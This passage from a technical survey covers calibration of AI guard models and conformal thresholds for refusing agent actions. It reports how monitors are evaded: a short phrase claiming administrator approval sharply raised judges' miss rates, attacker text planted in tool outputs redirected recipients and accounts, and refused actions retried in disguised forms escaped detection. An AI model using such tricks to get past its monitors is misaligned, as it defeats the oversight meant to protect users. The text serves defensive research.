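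Guard studies usually compute the expected calibration error (ECE) from the guard's confidence in its verdict, whether that verdict is "safe" or "unsafe". This can hide a guard's tendency to underestimate risk. Suppose a guard is 90% confident in each of 100 "safe" verdicts and 100 "unsafe" verdicts, and 85 of the "safe" verdicts and 95 of the "unsafe" ones are correct. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its ECE is zero, even though 15% of its "safe" verdicts are wrong, not the 10% its confidence implies.

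### Guards outside their usual format

Pham and colleagues measured these ECEs, in percentage points. The last row is their own guard:

| Guard | Agent runs (ATBench) | Policy violations (PolicyGuardBench) | User-defined policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.9 | 32.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 35.0 | 37.6 | 15.4 |
| AgentDoG | 33.6 | 46.3 | 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard | 45.0 | 15.2 | 8.2 |
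| DynaGuard | 22.0 | 45.7 | 19.4 |
| UniGuard | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

Good calibration on one input format is weak evidence of good calibration on another. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had an ECE of 4.5 points on user prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset and 49.2 on agent runs. Calibration also depends on the model's settings. Lek and colleagues ran the same model in its "strict" mode on the same OpenAI dataset and measured an ECE of 28.8 points.

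To train UniGuard, Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, replies, conversations and agent runs. Training compares the guard's confidence on one version of a case with the probability it gives the correct label on the other versions, and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Without this part of the training, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 30 points instead of 7.9, although the guard classified cases about equally well. The training cases are synthetic, so the result may not hold for real agent runs.

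LLaDA-Guard, by Lek and colleagues, estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and compares the two instead of predicting a verdict. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.8 points, the lowest of 13 guards, and the highest was 25.8. Its ECE on single datasets ranged from 1.9 to 16.0 points. These datasets contain chat messages, and each team's own guard performed best in that team's comparison.

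### Judges that reason and models that state a number

Letting a judge reason before its verdict generally improves accuracy, but it can make the scores less useful. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety classifier with its threshold set to flag 1% of safe texts. The classifier missed 60.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 86.2% with it. For one safe text, the probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. When scores cluster near 0 and 1, wrong verdicts get scores as extreme as right ones, and no threshold can separate them.

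Na (2026, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*) found that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning guard for text and images were 0 or 1. Na's own guard, which doesn't reason, had an expected calibration error of 4.3 points. Excluding the half of cases where its confidence was lowest reduced its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. A gate could use such scores to decide which actions to send to a person.

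Reasoning doesn't always make scores more extreme. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) asks models to predict from the early, innocent-looking steps of a plan whether it will end in an unethical act, and estimates each model's probability from repeated runs. Two Qwen3 models came closer to the spread of human ratings with reasoning switched on, though they also detected fewer of the unethical plans. Chegini and colleagues found that averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked well, but they tested this on checking answers against source documents, not on safety.

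Many commercial models don't expose the probabilities behind their verdicts, so Pham and colleagues couldn't compute expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer can prompt such a model for a probability, but the stated probability is often a poor substitute. Chegini and colleagues tested QwQ-32B without reasoning, with at most 1% of safe texts flagged. It caught 30.6% of unsafe texts when they used its internal probabilities and 10.0% when they used its stated confidence. Stated confidences tend to be a few round numbers, which leaves few places to put a threshold.

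The quality of stated confidence varies widely between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and lower scores are better. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105), but five models did worse than the guessing baseline. The questions were puzzles and factual ones, so the good scores don't show that these models can judge harm.

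A model's stated probabilities can be far too high and still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model's stated chances of solving 87 open mathematical problems averaged 62%, but it solved only 9. In random pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. A gate can use such a ranking if someone sets the threshold from labelled examples.

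*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges are similarly overconfident. A judge's internal activity may contain better estimates. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to minimise the Brier score. The probe was much better calibrated than stated confidence or repeated sampling, and needed about a tenth of the computation. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also found that a probe was close to calibrated where the model's stated confidence was too high. But a probe requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service usually don't have.

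### The 2024 study and simple repairs

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error for any guard was 14.4 points on user prompts and 11.4 on model replies. Many guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

The guards were worse calibrated on attack prompts, which are designed to get past a model's safety training. Across the six guards that could judge prompts, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 21 points on the ordinary benchmarks and 51 on the attack prompts. WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9 points on the attack prompts even though it classified them well, with an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct.

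Liu and colleagues tried several repairs that don't require retraining. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a number T, which someone chooses using labelled examples:

ln(new p/(1 − new p)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) / T

With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.06 becomes 0.20. The ranking and verdicts at a cut-off of 0.5 stay the same, but verdicts at C = 0.2 can change. Temperature scaling can't correct the scores in the third group of the invented test, because no positive T moves a score of 0.15 above 0.5.

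Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It measures the guard's bias by giving it an empty input, divides each class's probability by the result, and rescales the two to add up to 1. Llama Guard 3 called a blank prompt safe with probability 0.905. If it then gives a real prompt a 0.70 probability of being safe, the corrected probability of harm is

(0.30/0.095) / (0.30/0.095 + 0.70/0.905) ≈ 0.80.

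On the attack prompts, temperature scaling reduced the six guards' average ECE from 50.8 to 49.1 points, and contextual calibration reduced it to 43.9. On ordinary model replies, temperature scaling usually improved calibration slightly, but contextual calibration often made it worse. Contextual calibration raised the ECE of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard on replies, from 11.4 to 33.3 points.

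Temperature scaling works better when the temperature is chosen on examples from the same source as the test prompts. For the original Llama Guard on one set of prompts, a temperature chosen on a different dataset reduced the ECE from 28.6 to 26.0 points, while one chosen on 100 examples from the same source reduced it to 19.9. Pham and colleagues found larger gains from simple corrections to their newer guard. Its average ECE was 18.5 points after temperature scaling and 15.3 after contextual calibration, but training for calibration still worked much better.

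### When harmful actions are rare

Benchmarks often contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones, but most of what a real agent does is harmless. If a judge flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, an action it flags on an evenly split benchmark is harmful with probability 0.90/(0.90 + 0.01), or 98.9%.

Now suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. A flagged action is therefore harmful with probability 90/1,089, or 8.3%. The judge's error rates are the same as before, and a flagged action is still 83 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But 8.3% is below C = 0.2, so a gate that used the correct probability would allow every action this judge flagged.

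*PreAct-Bench* applies the same reasoning to its own results, assuming that 8% of cases are harmful. This figure comes from studies of malicious user requests, which the paper acknowledges is only a rough proxy for how often agents misbehave. At that rate, all of GPT-5.4's flags would be correct, but it missed 31% of the unethical plans. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but about two-thirds of its flags would be false. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends a related adjustment, multiplying a model's failure rate for each kind of harm by how often that kind occurs in real use.

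The general correction works on odds, where a probability p has odds p/(1 − p):

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of harm in use / odds of harm in the calibration data)

On the balanced benchmark, an action the judge flags has odds of 90 to 1 of being harmful. Multiplying by 1/999 to correct for the lower base rate gives odds of 0.09, or a probability of 8.3% again. A guard calibrated on balanced data would have to state a probability of 0.996 for the corrected probability to reach 0.2. A reasoning guard that puts nearly all its scores at 0 or 1 can barely distinguish between probabilities that close to 1.

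LLaDA-Guard's score is easy to correct for the actual base rate of harm because it equals the log-odds of harm under the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If 1 in 1,000 texts is unsafe, the correction subtracts ln 999, or about 6.9, from the score.

The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful actions has changed, and that harmful and harmless actions each still resemble those in the calibration data. If real harmless actions are easier to recognise and the judge flags only 0.1% of them, the chance that a flagged action is harmful rises from 8.3% to 47%. If a new attack instead reduces the share of harmful actions caught from 90% to 50%, that chance falls from 8.3% to 4.8%. Both rates can also change because agents choose which actions to propose, partly in response to earlier refusals. If the original scores were badly calibrated, their errors remain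 after the correction.

It also requires the base rate of harmful actions in actual use, which Lek and colleagues note is often unknown. The rate depends on the situation, as Lim and Neo's coding sessions showed, so a single average isn't enough. Where 3 actions in 100 are harmful, an action flagged by the same judge has a 74% chance of being harmful. A gate that applied the overall rate of 1 in 1,000 in that situation would allow actions it should refuse.

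### A calibrated average is not an upper bound

Even perfect calibration doesn't give the protection of the Bayesian bound. In the example of the old branches, the average probability of harm, 0.104, is perfectly calibrated if 10 of every 100 users who make the request mean only their local branches. But the probability for those 10 users is 0.95, about nine times the average, while for the other 90 it is below the average.

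The errors cancel only because users mean different things. At a company where everyone means the local branches, every such deletion has a 0.95 probability of harm, and a gate that kept scoring them at 0.104 would allow them all.

The cautious gate outputs 0.95 for all 100 users. This is a valid upper bound for each of them, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is about 85 percentage points. Adjusting the bound to improve its calibration would pull it towards the average of 0.104 and remove the guarantee. Calibration is therefore the right test for an average but not for an upper bound, which should be too high most of the time.

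### Labels that people dispute

Calibration also depends on who decides which cases count as harmful. When two people independently judged the same plans in *PreAct-Bench*, their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The developers had already removed annotators who scored very poorly against the benchmark's labels, which a language model had helped to produce. Some may have been careless, but removing people for disagreeing with the labels can also make a dispute look smaller than it is.

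The correct score also depends on how reviewers' answers are combined into a label. For the action that 30 of 100 reviewers called harmful, a guard calibrated to individual answers should output 0.30. A guard calibrated to the majority view should output a score close to 0, and one calibrated to labels that require only a single objection for "harmful" should output a score close to 1. All three guards could have an ECE of zero on their own labels, but with C at 0.2, only the guard calibrated to the majority view would allow the action.

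## Setting the threshold with a finite-sample guarantee

A gate can have a guaranteed limit on its miss rate even if its scores are badly calibrated. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a method that takes any harm score and a set of labelled examples, and finds the loosest threshold that keeps the average error within a chosen limit. The method needs no list of hypotheses and no assumption about how the scores arise. A poor score does not weaken the guarantee, but it makes the gate refuse more actions that are acceptable.

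### The rule and its proof

Collect n harmful actions that played no part in building the score, and score each one. At a threshold C, the gate misses those that score below C. Choose the highest C for which

(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ β,

where β is the miss budget. In this section, the gate also refuses an action that scores exactly C, because the proof requires it.

Suppose there are 39 labelled harmful actions and the budget is 10%. The rule permits three misses, since (3 + 1)/40 = 10%. If the four lowest scores are 0.04, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.22, the threshold C is 0.22. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so 0.22 doesn't have to mean a 22% chance of harm.

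The gate misses a new harmful action only if the action scores below 0.22, which would put it among the four lowest of the 40 scores, counting its own. If the 40 actions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a miss is at most 4/40, or 10%. In general, C is the jth lowest score, where j is (n + 1)β rounded down, and the chance of a miss is at most j/(n + 1). *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a model that withholds doubtful answers. With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% error limit, j is 19, so at most 18 wrong calibration answers get through and the expected error is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

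*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the gate becomes stricter. The proof compares the actual threshold with the one the gate's owner would choose if they could also see the new case. At that second threshold, the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most β, and because the choice treats all the cases alike, the new case's expected loss is also at most β. The actual threshold is chosen without the new case, so the "+ 1" counts that case's loss as 1, the maximum. This makes the actual threshold at least as strict as the other, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss.

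That last step fails for some losses people might want to control, such as the share of allowed actions that are harmful, because they can rise as the gate gets stricter. If a loose gate allows 100 actions, 2 of them harmful, and a stricter one allows only 10, 1 of them harmful, the share rises from 2% to 10%. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the rule can exceed its budget by almost any amount for losses like this. Two recent papers prove weaker guarantees. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the guarantee depends on how much the risk changes when one case joins or leaves the calibration set. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the budget holds approximately if there are many more calibration cases than candidate thresholds.

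### An average, and an easy way to meet it

The 10% in the example is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new action. A gate's owner has only one calibration set, which may give a worse threshold than average. With 99 harmful actions and a 5% budget, the threshold's true miss rate is above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and above 10% for about 2.5%. These figures assume independent actions and no ties.

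A stronger version replaces the corrected error with an upper confidence limit on the miss rate, so that the true miss rate stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires about three times as many examples at δ = 0.05.

Both versions can be satisfied trivially by refusing every action. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) states the condition that the strictest setting must always meet the budget. A gate always satisfies this condition because refusing everything misses no harmful actions, and the rule selects that setting when no other threshold qualifies. Without the false-block rate, a certificate is therefore uninformative.

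### How many labelled harms it takes

Even with no misses at all, the corrected error is 1/(n + 1), so the smallest budget that n examples can certify is 1/(n + 1). With 52 labelled violations, for instance, no budget below 1/53, or 1.9%, is possible. The minimum numbers of labelled harms are:

| Miss budget | Average guarantee | Guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
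| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |

With only the minimum number of harmful examples, C is the lowest score among them, so a single harmful action that appears harmless and scores low can make the gate block most of what the agent does. With more examples, C can be set above the scores of a few such actions.

Long tasks need a much smaller miss budget per step. Ray certifies a whole episode of H steps by giving each step a miss budget of β/H. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so the share of unsafe episodes stays within β. For a 5% risk over 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%, which requires 1,999 labelled violations. In a simulation with 20-step episodes, where the assumptions held exactly, episode budgets of 1%, 5% and 20% led to unsafe episode rates of 0.98%, 4.86% and 18.2%.

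Ray's sum allows for a harmful proposal at every step. If the agent proposes an average of two harmful actions per episode, the same reasoning gives a sufficient miss budget of 2.5%, which can be certified with 39 violations. But this requires knowing the average, which may rise if the agent tries again after refusals.

Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the split. Ray scores each episode by its lowest-scoring harmful action, which the gate would miss first, and applies the rule to these episode scores. A 5% budget then requires at least 19 episodes, however long they are. The episodes must now be exchangeable, and recordings made without a gate don't show what the agent would do after a refusal.

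The budget also has a different meaning here, since it limits the share of all episodes that end in harm, including those in which the agent never proposes anything harmful. If 19 recorded episodes contain no harm, the corrected error is 1/20 at every threshold, and the rule certifies a gate that allows everything. The resulting guarantee is correct about how often harm occurs on average, but it does not measure whether the gate can recognise harm.

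### Twenty-three judges and 35 violations

Ray tested the rule on 23 language-model judges, using 132 items from the benchmark AgentDojo. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant in material the agent reads. Each judge scored every item from 0 to 100. Ray then split the items into halves 500 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring the errors on the other.

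With a 5% budget, the rule made every judge refuse everything because there were too few violations. Each half of the data had only 17 or 18 of the 35, and the smallest budgets the rule can certify with those counts are 1/18 (5.6%) and 1/19 (5.3%). Even a perfect judge would have had to refuse everything. A 5% budget would have required at least 19 violations in each half.

With a 10% budget, j is 1 whichever half is used for calibration, so the threshold is the lowest score of any violation in that half. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, then missed 1.0% of violations and blocked 78% of ordinary requests. Without ties, the expected miss rate would have been about 5%. Ties probably account for much of the difference, because judges tend to give round scores and the gate refuses everything that scores exactly at the threshold. With a 20% budget, the measured miss rate was 13.8%, but its upper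 confidence limit was 26.4%.

Ray tried four budgets for each judge, for a total of 92 combinations. In 24 of them the gate refused everything, and in 26 the upper confidence limit on the miss rate was within the budget. In the other 42, the measured miss rate was within the budget but the upper limit wasn't. The items were short instructions without the agent's history or tool-call details, so the false-block rates may not carry over to a working agent.

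A smaller test on 60 labelled tool calls shows how much the quality of the score matters. With a 10% budget, a judge with half a billion parameters had to block every call. The false-block rate was 58% for a judge with 3 billion parameters and 3% for one with 7 billion.

### A budget for each kind of argument

Errors can stay within a single budget even when they are concentrated in the most dangerous place. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) study this problem in the arguments of tool calls in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*. In a call that sends an email, for example, text from a web page may reasonably affect the body, but it should not determine the recipient. They count a violation when untrusted text changes an argument against the user's wishes and the gate lets the changed value through.

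If a share p of all arguments have a certain role, such as naming a recipient or an account, violations in that role contribute p times the role's own violation rate to the overall rate. An overall rate of at most β therefore allows a rate as high as β/p in that role. Recipients and accounts made up about 12% of arguments in the study, so a 1% overall budget allows a rate of about 8% among them. In an extreme case, on the InjecAgent benchmark with a 10% overall budget, the gate kept the overall rate at 2.9% while letting through every attacked recipient or account.

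The remedy is to give each role its own threshold and budget. The score for an argument is its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. Calibration used 145 to 531 examples of recipients and accounts, depending on the model that ran the agent, enough for a 1% budget. The measured violation rate was at most 0.3%.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, were too rare to certify a 1% budget on their own. Each calibration set contained between 0 and 22 of them, and the smallest budget they could certify averaged from 6.7% to 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with recipients, accounts and commands. The pool can meet a 1% budget, but the guarantee applies only to the pool as a whole. If credentials were 5% of the pool, their own violation rate could be as high as 20% while the pool still met that budget.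 The tests produced no credential violations, but all six models together supplied about 91 credentials, which support only a limit of about 3% with 95% confidence. A 1% limit would take about 300 credentials with no violations.

On recorded runs, separate thresholds reduced the attack success rate from 39.7% without a defence to zero, but task success also fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the gate rejected every flagged call. Replacing flagged arguments with trusted values instead kept task success at 25.2%. A simpler defence, which also checks each argument but has no conformal guarantee, let 2.1% of attacks succeed and kept task success at 27.2% even when it rejected flagged calls. These figures are estimates, because nobody reran the agents after the gate had intervened.

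Separating the roles also mattered more than the conformal correction. When the team tested thresholds on new models and attacks without recalibrating, both fixed and conformal thresholds for each role met a 2% budget in every condition, while a single conformal threshold met it in 57.5% of cases. After recalibration in the new conditions, the conformal thresholds met the budget in 97.5% of cases and the fixed ones in 89.4%.

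These budgets are measured over all arguments with a given role, attacked or not. This makes little difference in the benchmarks, where 85% to 94% of recipients and accounts were under attack. But if attackers reached only 1% of them in real use, a gate that let every attack through would still meet a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues also describe a version calibrated only on attacked arguments, which avoids this problem.

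### Phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the conformal rule sets the threshold for refusal. A second model reviews refused actions and decides whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent reconsider. Both models receive the user's original goal and treat all text on the screen as untrusted.

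With 1,075 steps and a 5% budget, the rule set the threshold at 0.952. The gate then executed 89.95% of steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and executed. Fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 executed slightly fewer steps and led to harm in 0.56% to 1.86% of them. The conformal rule was the most permissive option tested, as expected when harm is below the budget. However, Feng and colleagues describe the 1,075 steps as both the calibration pool and the holdout set, so the 2.42% may not come from an independent test.

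Adjusting the threshold also compensated for a worse score. When the team removed the protection of the user's goal, the rule lowered the threshold to 0.378 to stay within the same budget, and 4.19% of steps were harmful and executed.

The budget is again a share of all steps, not a miss rate, so a gate that allows everything meets it if fewer than 5% of proposed steps are harmful. The guarantee also covers only the threshold. In another test at the same threshold, 93.3% of steps ran and harm rose to 5.67%, above the budget, apparently because the second model let some refused actions go ahead. A guarantee for the whole system would have to include what happens after a refusal in the loss.

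The published proof also has a gap. It assumes that the new step's expected loss equals the expected average loss over all n + 1 steps at the chosen threshold. But that threshold depends only on the other n steps, so exchangeability doesn't justify the claim. Comparing the chosen threshold with one set on all n + 1 steps, as in the standard proof, fixes this.

Feng and colleagues also ran CORA on 150 harmful phone tasks that people had written separately from the calibration data. Harm occurred in 4.37% of steps with CORA, compared with 3.58% for the phone agent AutoGLM without the gate. But CORA executed far more steps (79.8% against 44.4%), and a smaller share of its executed steps was harmful (5.3% against 6.4%). The guarantee doesn't apply to this test because the new tasks and the calibration steps were not exchangeable.

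### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails whenever the harmful actions encountered in use differ from the labelled ones. Rahman and colleagues use a standard bound for this case, under which the error rate is at most β + d if no event's probability differs by more than d between the calibration conditions and the new ones. With d = 0.3, a 5% limit on the error rate rises to 35%, and in practice d is seldom known.

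An attacker can change the conditions deliberately. Ray calibrated a judge to a 10% budget and measured a miss rate of 3.7%. Adding text that made the violations look approved raised the miss rate to 88.9%. If someone could show that no attack adds more than η to the miss rate at any threshold, calibrating to β − η would restore the guarantee. But for 8 of 11 judges, a single short phrase claiming an administrator's approval added 20 to 60 percentage points to the miss rate at a fixed threshold. If η is near that large, no positive budget remains and the gate has to refuse everything.

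Retries can cause a milder form of the same problem, because attempts after a refusal may be harder to recognise than anything in the calibration set.

Recalibrating helps if new labels are available, but the gate may then interfere with many harmless arguments. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks that left no copy of the attacker's text for the score to match. After recalibration, 0.04% of all recipient and account arguments were violations that the gate let through, well within the 2% limit. But the gate interfered with 84% of harmless arguments, because its score had become almost useless.

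#### Guarantees that hold at every moment

Someone who keeps recalibrating and checking will eventually get an unlucky result, so a guarantee for one fixed time isn't enough. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds to the measured risk a margin that covers all sample sizes at once. This margin is larger than the one for a single fixed time, which is larger than the one for a guarantee that holds only on average.

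Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, also allow the model to change during use. They limit the failure rate among the outputs that a system releases, and a deterministic checker marks every output as a pass or a failure. Their method keeps a running total for each of 15 candidate thresholds, like the capital of someone betting that the threshold is safe. The capital starts at 1. For each output that the threshold would release, it changes by a factor of

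1 + λβ after a pass, or 1 − λ(1 − β) after a failure,

where λ is the size of the bet and β is here the failure budget. With β = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, a pass multiplies the capital by 1.025 and a failure multiplies it by 0.525. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average factor is exactly 1, and at higher rates it is below 1. An unsafe threshold is therefore unlikely ever to build up much capital, by the same inequality of Ville's that protects the weight of the true hypothesis in the Bayesian bound.

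The method certifies a threshold when that threshold's capital reaches a target, and then uses the loosest certified threshold. For 15 thresholds and δ = 0.05, the target is initially about 490. At this fixed bet, a threshold reaches the target after about 250 passes in a row, and each failure cancels the gain from 26 passes. The theorem then limits the failure rate at all times to β plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more outputs. The theorem assumes that the failure rate rises steadily with the score and that conditions drift only slowly.

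Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 streams of questions in medicine, law, finance and other fields, and none exceeded its budget. With budgets of 5% to 25%, the new method released about 53% of its answers on average. Ordinary conformal risk control also stayed within budget on all 480 streams, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and budget. The team then tested both methods on another 160 streams, with the questions in a deliberately difficult order. The new method again had no breaches, while ordinary conformal risk control had 36. However, the new method avoided breaches partly by refusing everything in 9 of the 16 arrangements.

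Those tests used a checker that had the right answers. A gate for shell commands usually has no such checker, and the theorem does not cover using an imperfect judge instead.

#### Limits that no method can avoid

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives a minimum refusal rate. Suppose a share μ of all outputs are wrong, and at most a share β of the released ones may be. If the system releases a share r, the wrong outputs number at most βr among those released, plus all 1 − r of those withheld. So μ ≤ βr + 1 − r, which gives

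share refused ≥ (μ − β)/(1 − β).

If 20% of an agent's proposals are harmful and at most 5% of the allowed proposals may be harmful, the gate must refuse at least 15.8% of all proposals. Only a gate that ranks harmful proposals perfectly above harmless ones can refuse so few. If fewer than 5% of proposals are harmful, the gate can meet this budget without refusing any, which is one more reason to set the budget on the miss rate instead.

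Certificates were hard to obtain in practice. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and budget, with budgets of at most 20% and a required confidence of 90%. The best of three statistical bounds certified 80 of them. The models were often wrong on the tasks, which were extracting information, answering questions and classifying text. Certificates could therefore be easier to obtain for an agent that rarely proposes harmful actions.

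Kotte also calibrated on one dataset and ran the system on another. The error rate among released outputs exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers. An adaptive method, which corrects its threshold after each outcome as Zhang and colleagues' safe optimisation does, failed just as often. A monitor similar to Khosravi and Huo's had no violations, but it also needed the outcomes of the outputs it withheld.

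Kotte proves that this requirement is unavoidable. If conditions can change arbitrarily and the system sees outcomes only for what it releases, any method that ever releases anything can be made to break an anytime guarantee. Roughly, the system can't distinguish situations that differ only in the withheld outputs, so it can't determine from its record when releasing them would be safe. This is the selective-labels problem again, so a gate's owner has to get the missing outcomes from elsewhere or assume that conditions change slowly.

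### Compared with the Bayesian bound

The conformal and Bayesian guarantees limit different quantities:

| | Conformal threshold | Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The share of harmful actions that the gate allows | The probability of harm of each allowed action |
| When it holds | On average over calibration sets and new actions | At all times, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| What it needs | Labelled harms that are exchangeable with future ones | The true hypothesis on the list, and an exact posterior |
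| If the agent searches for gaps | It can fail | It still holds |

Conformal control doesn't require any of the hypotheses to be true, so it can correct some of the errors that make a Bayesian gate fail. In the earlier example, the posterior concentrated on hypothesis M1, which gave risky actions a 1% chance of harm when the true chance was 50%. An averaging gate with C at 0.2 allowed them all. About 10 of the 2,000 observations were harms, and 10 labelled harms are enough to certify a 10% miss budget, since 1/11 is 9.1%. All ten have a score of 0.01, so the rule sets C at 0.01 and the gate refuses every risky action. This works here because M1 still gives risky actions higher scores than ordinary ones, even though the scores are far too low.

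Conformal control also works well when harmful actions become more or less common, provided that the calibration set contains only harmful actions. If an agent starts to propose harmful actions ten times as often, the gate still misses the same share of them, as long as the kinds of harmful action stay the same. The number of misses still rises tenfold, because the budget limits only the share missed.

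The Bayesian bound is stronger for a single unusual action. With a miss budget of 5%, a conformal gate may miss every harmful database deletion if such deletions make up 4% of harmful actions. The Bayesian gate must keep the risk of each deletion below C, and it can block a kind of harm that has never occurred if a plausible hypothesis predicts it. Conformal control can only use the score to detect that kind of harm.

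A developer can combine the Bayesian and conformal methods by using the harm posterior's average or its cautious maximum as the score and setting the threshold on labelled harms. The conformal guarantee then holds even if every hypothesis is wrong. To keep the Bayesian guarantee as well, the developer must use the cautious maximum, compute it exactly, and set the threshold no higher than the original C. The gate must then reject every action that either method would reject, including the harmless ones.

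## What caution costs, and what to do after a refusal

A gate that refuses everything satisfies both the Bayesian bound and the conformal guarantee. To choose a more useful setting, its owner has to decide how many harmless actions are worth refusing in order to prevent a single harmful one.

### A refusal threshold from two costs

Let a miss cost λ and a false block cost w, in the same units, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If an action does harm with probability p, allowing it costs λp on average and refusing it costs w(1 − p). Refusing is at least as cheap when

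λp ≥ w(1 − p), that is, when p ≥ w/(λ + w).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the gate should refuse when the probability of harm is 1% or more. The threshold of 0.2 in earlier examples implies that a miss is only four times as bad, which seems too low for most irreversible damage. Deleting the old branches had an average probability of harm of 0.104, so refusing is better if a miss is more than about 8.6 times as bad as a false block. If a miss is more than 11 times as bad, it is worth acting on a judge's flags even when only 8.3% of them are right.

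The consequences of a mistake also vary between actions. Losing a temporary file may be no worse than an unnecessary refusal, which puts the threshold at 50%. Losing the only copy of a customer database might be 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, which puts the threshold at about 0.01%. A gate could use a separate threshold for each kind of action. But a threshold of 0.01% is useful only if the gate can distinguish a 0.005% probability of harm from a 0.02% one, and current guards are far too inaccurate to do that.

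### The frontier between misses and false blocks

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, but the gate's information determines which combinations of errors are possible. Ray illustrates this with an artificial judge whose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for acceptable actions and 2.5 for harmful ones. The middle column below shows the results of moving this judge's threshold, and the last column shows the results for a better judge, with the centres 3.5 apart.

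| Miss rate | False-block rate, centres 2.5 apart | False-block rate, centres 3.5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 20% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 43% | 12% |

Each column is part of a frontier, which gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the rule that reaches it. For each action, compute

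P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | acceptable)

and refuse the actions with the highest ratios first. The ratio measures how much harm the gate catches per false block, so this order buys the most safety for any given number of false blocks. It follows that no other way of processing the same evidence can do better.

Better evidence can move the frontier. More evidence never makes the best possible rule worse, because the rule can ignore it, but a particular judge may fail to use it. Ray showed judges two versions of each of 123 tool calls. The instruction behind the call came from the user in one version and, in the other, unauthorised version, from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. The calls were identical, so a judge that saw only the call could do no better than the 50% expected by chance. When the source was visible, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised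 version the higher score 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 50% for one with half a billion.

Extra evidence can make a judge worse at catching attacks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for robots with and without the robot's camera image. With the image, one guardrail's false-alarm rate fell from 26.8% to 18.1%, and the robot completed 50.7% of safe tasks instead of 45.2%, compared with 61.9% when it had no guardrail. Across the guardrails, completion depended closely on the false-alarm rate. However, the image also diluted the safety signal and let more attacks through. This looks more like a shift in the balance between false alarms and missed attacks than an improvement in the guardrail's ability to tell safe tasks from attacks.

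A single accuracy figure doesn't show where a judge's frontier lies. Ray found three judges that each ranked harmful items above acceptable ones around 81% of the time but differed visibly at low false-block rates. The frontier also depends on the kind of harm. Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of violations in a small set of tool calls while blocking 9% of acceptable ones. On AgentDojo's planted instructions, it caught only 54%, with a false-block rate of 10%.

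### A refusal changes what the agent proposes next

The frontier describes a single decision, but an agent must usually decide what to do after a refusal. It may give up, choose a safer route or try the same action in another form. The downside of the first refusal depends on which it does.

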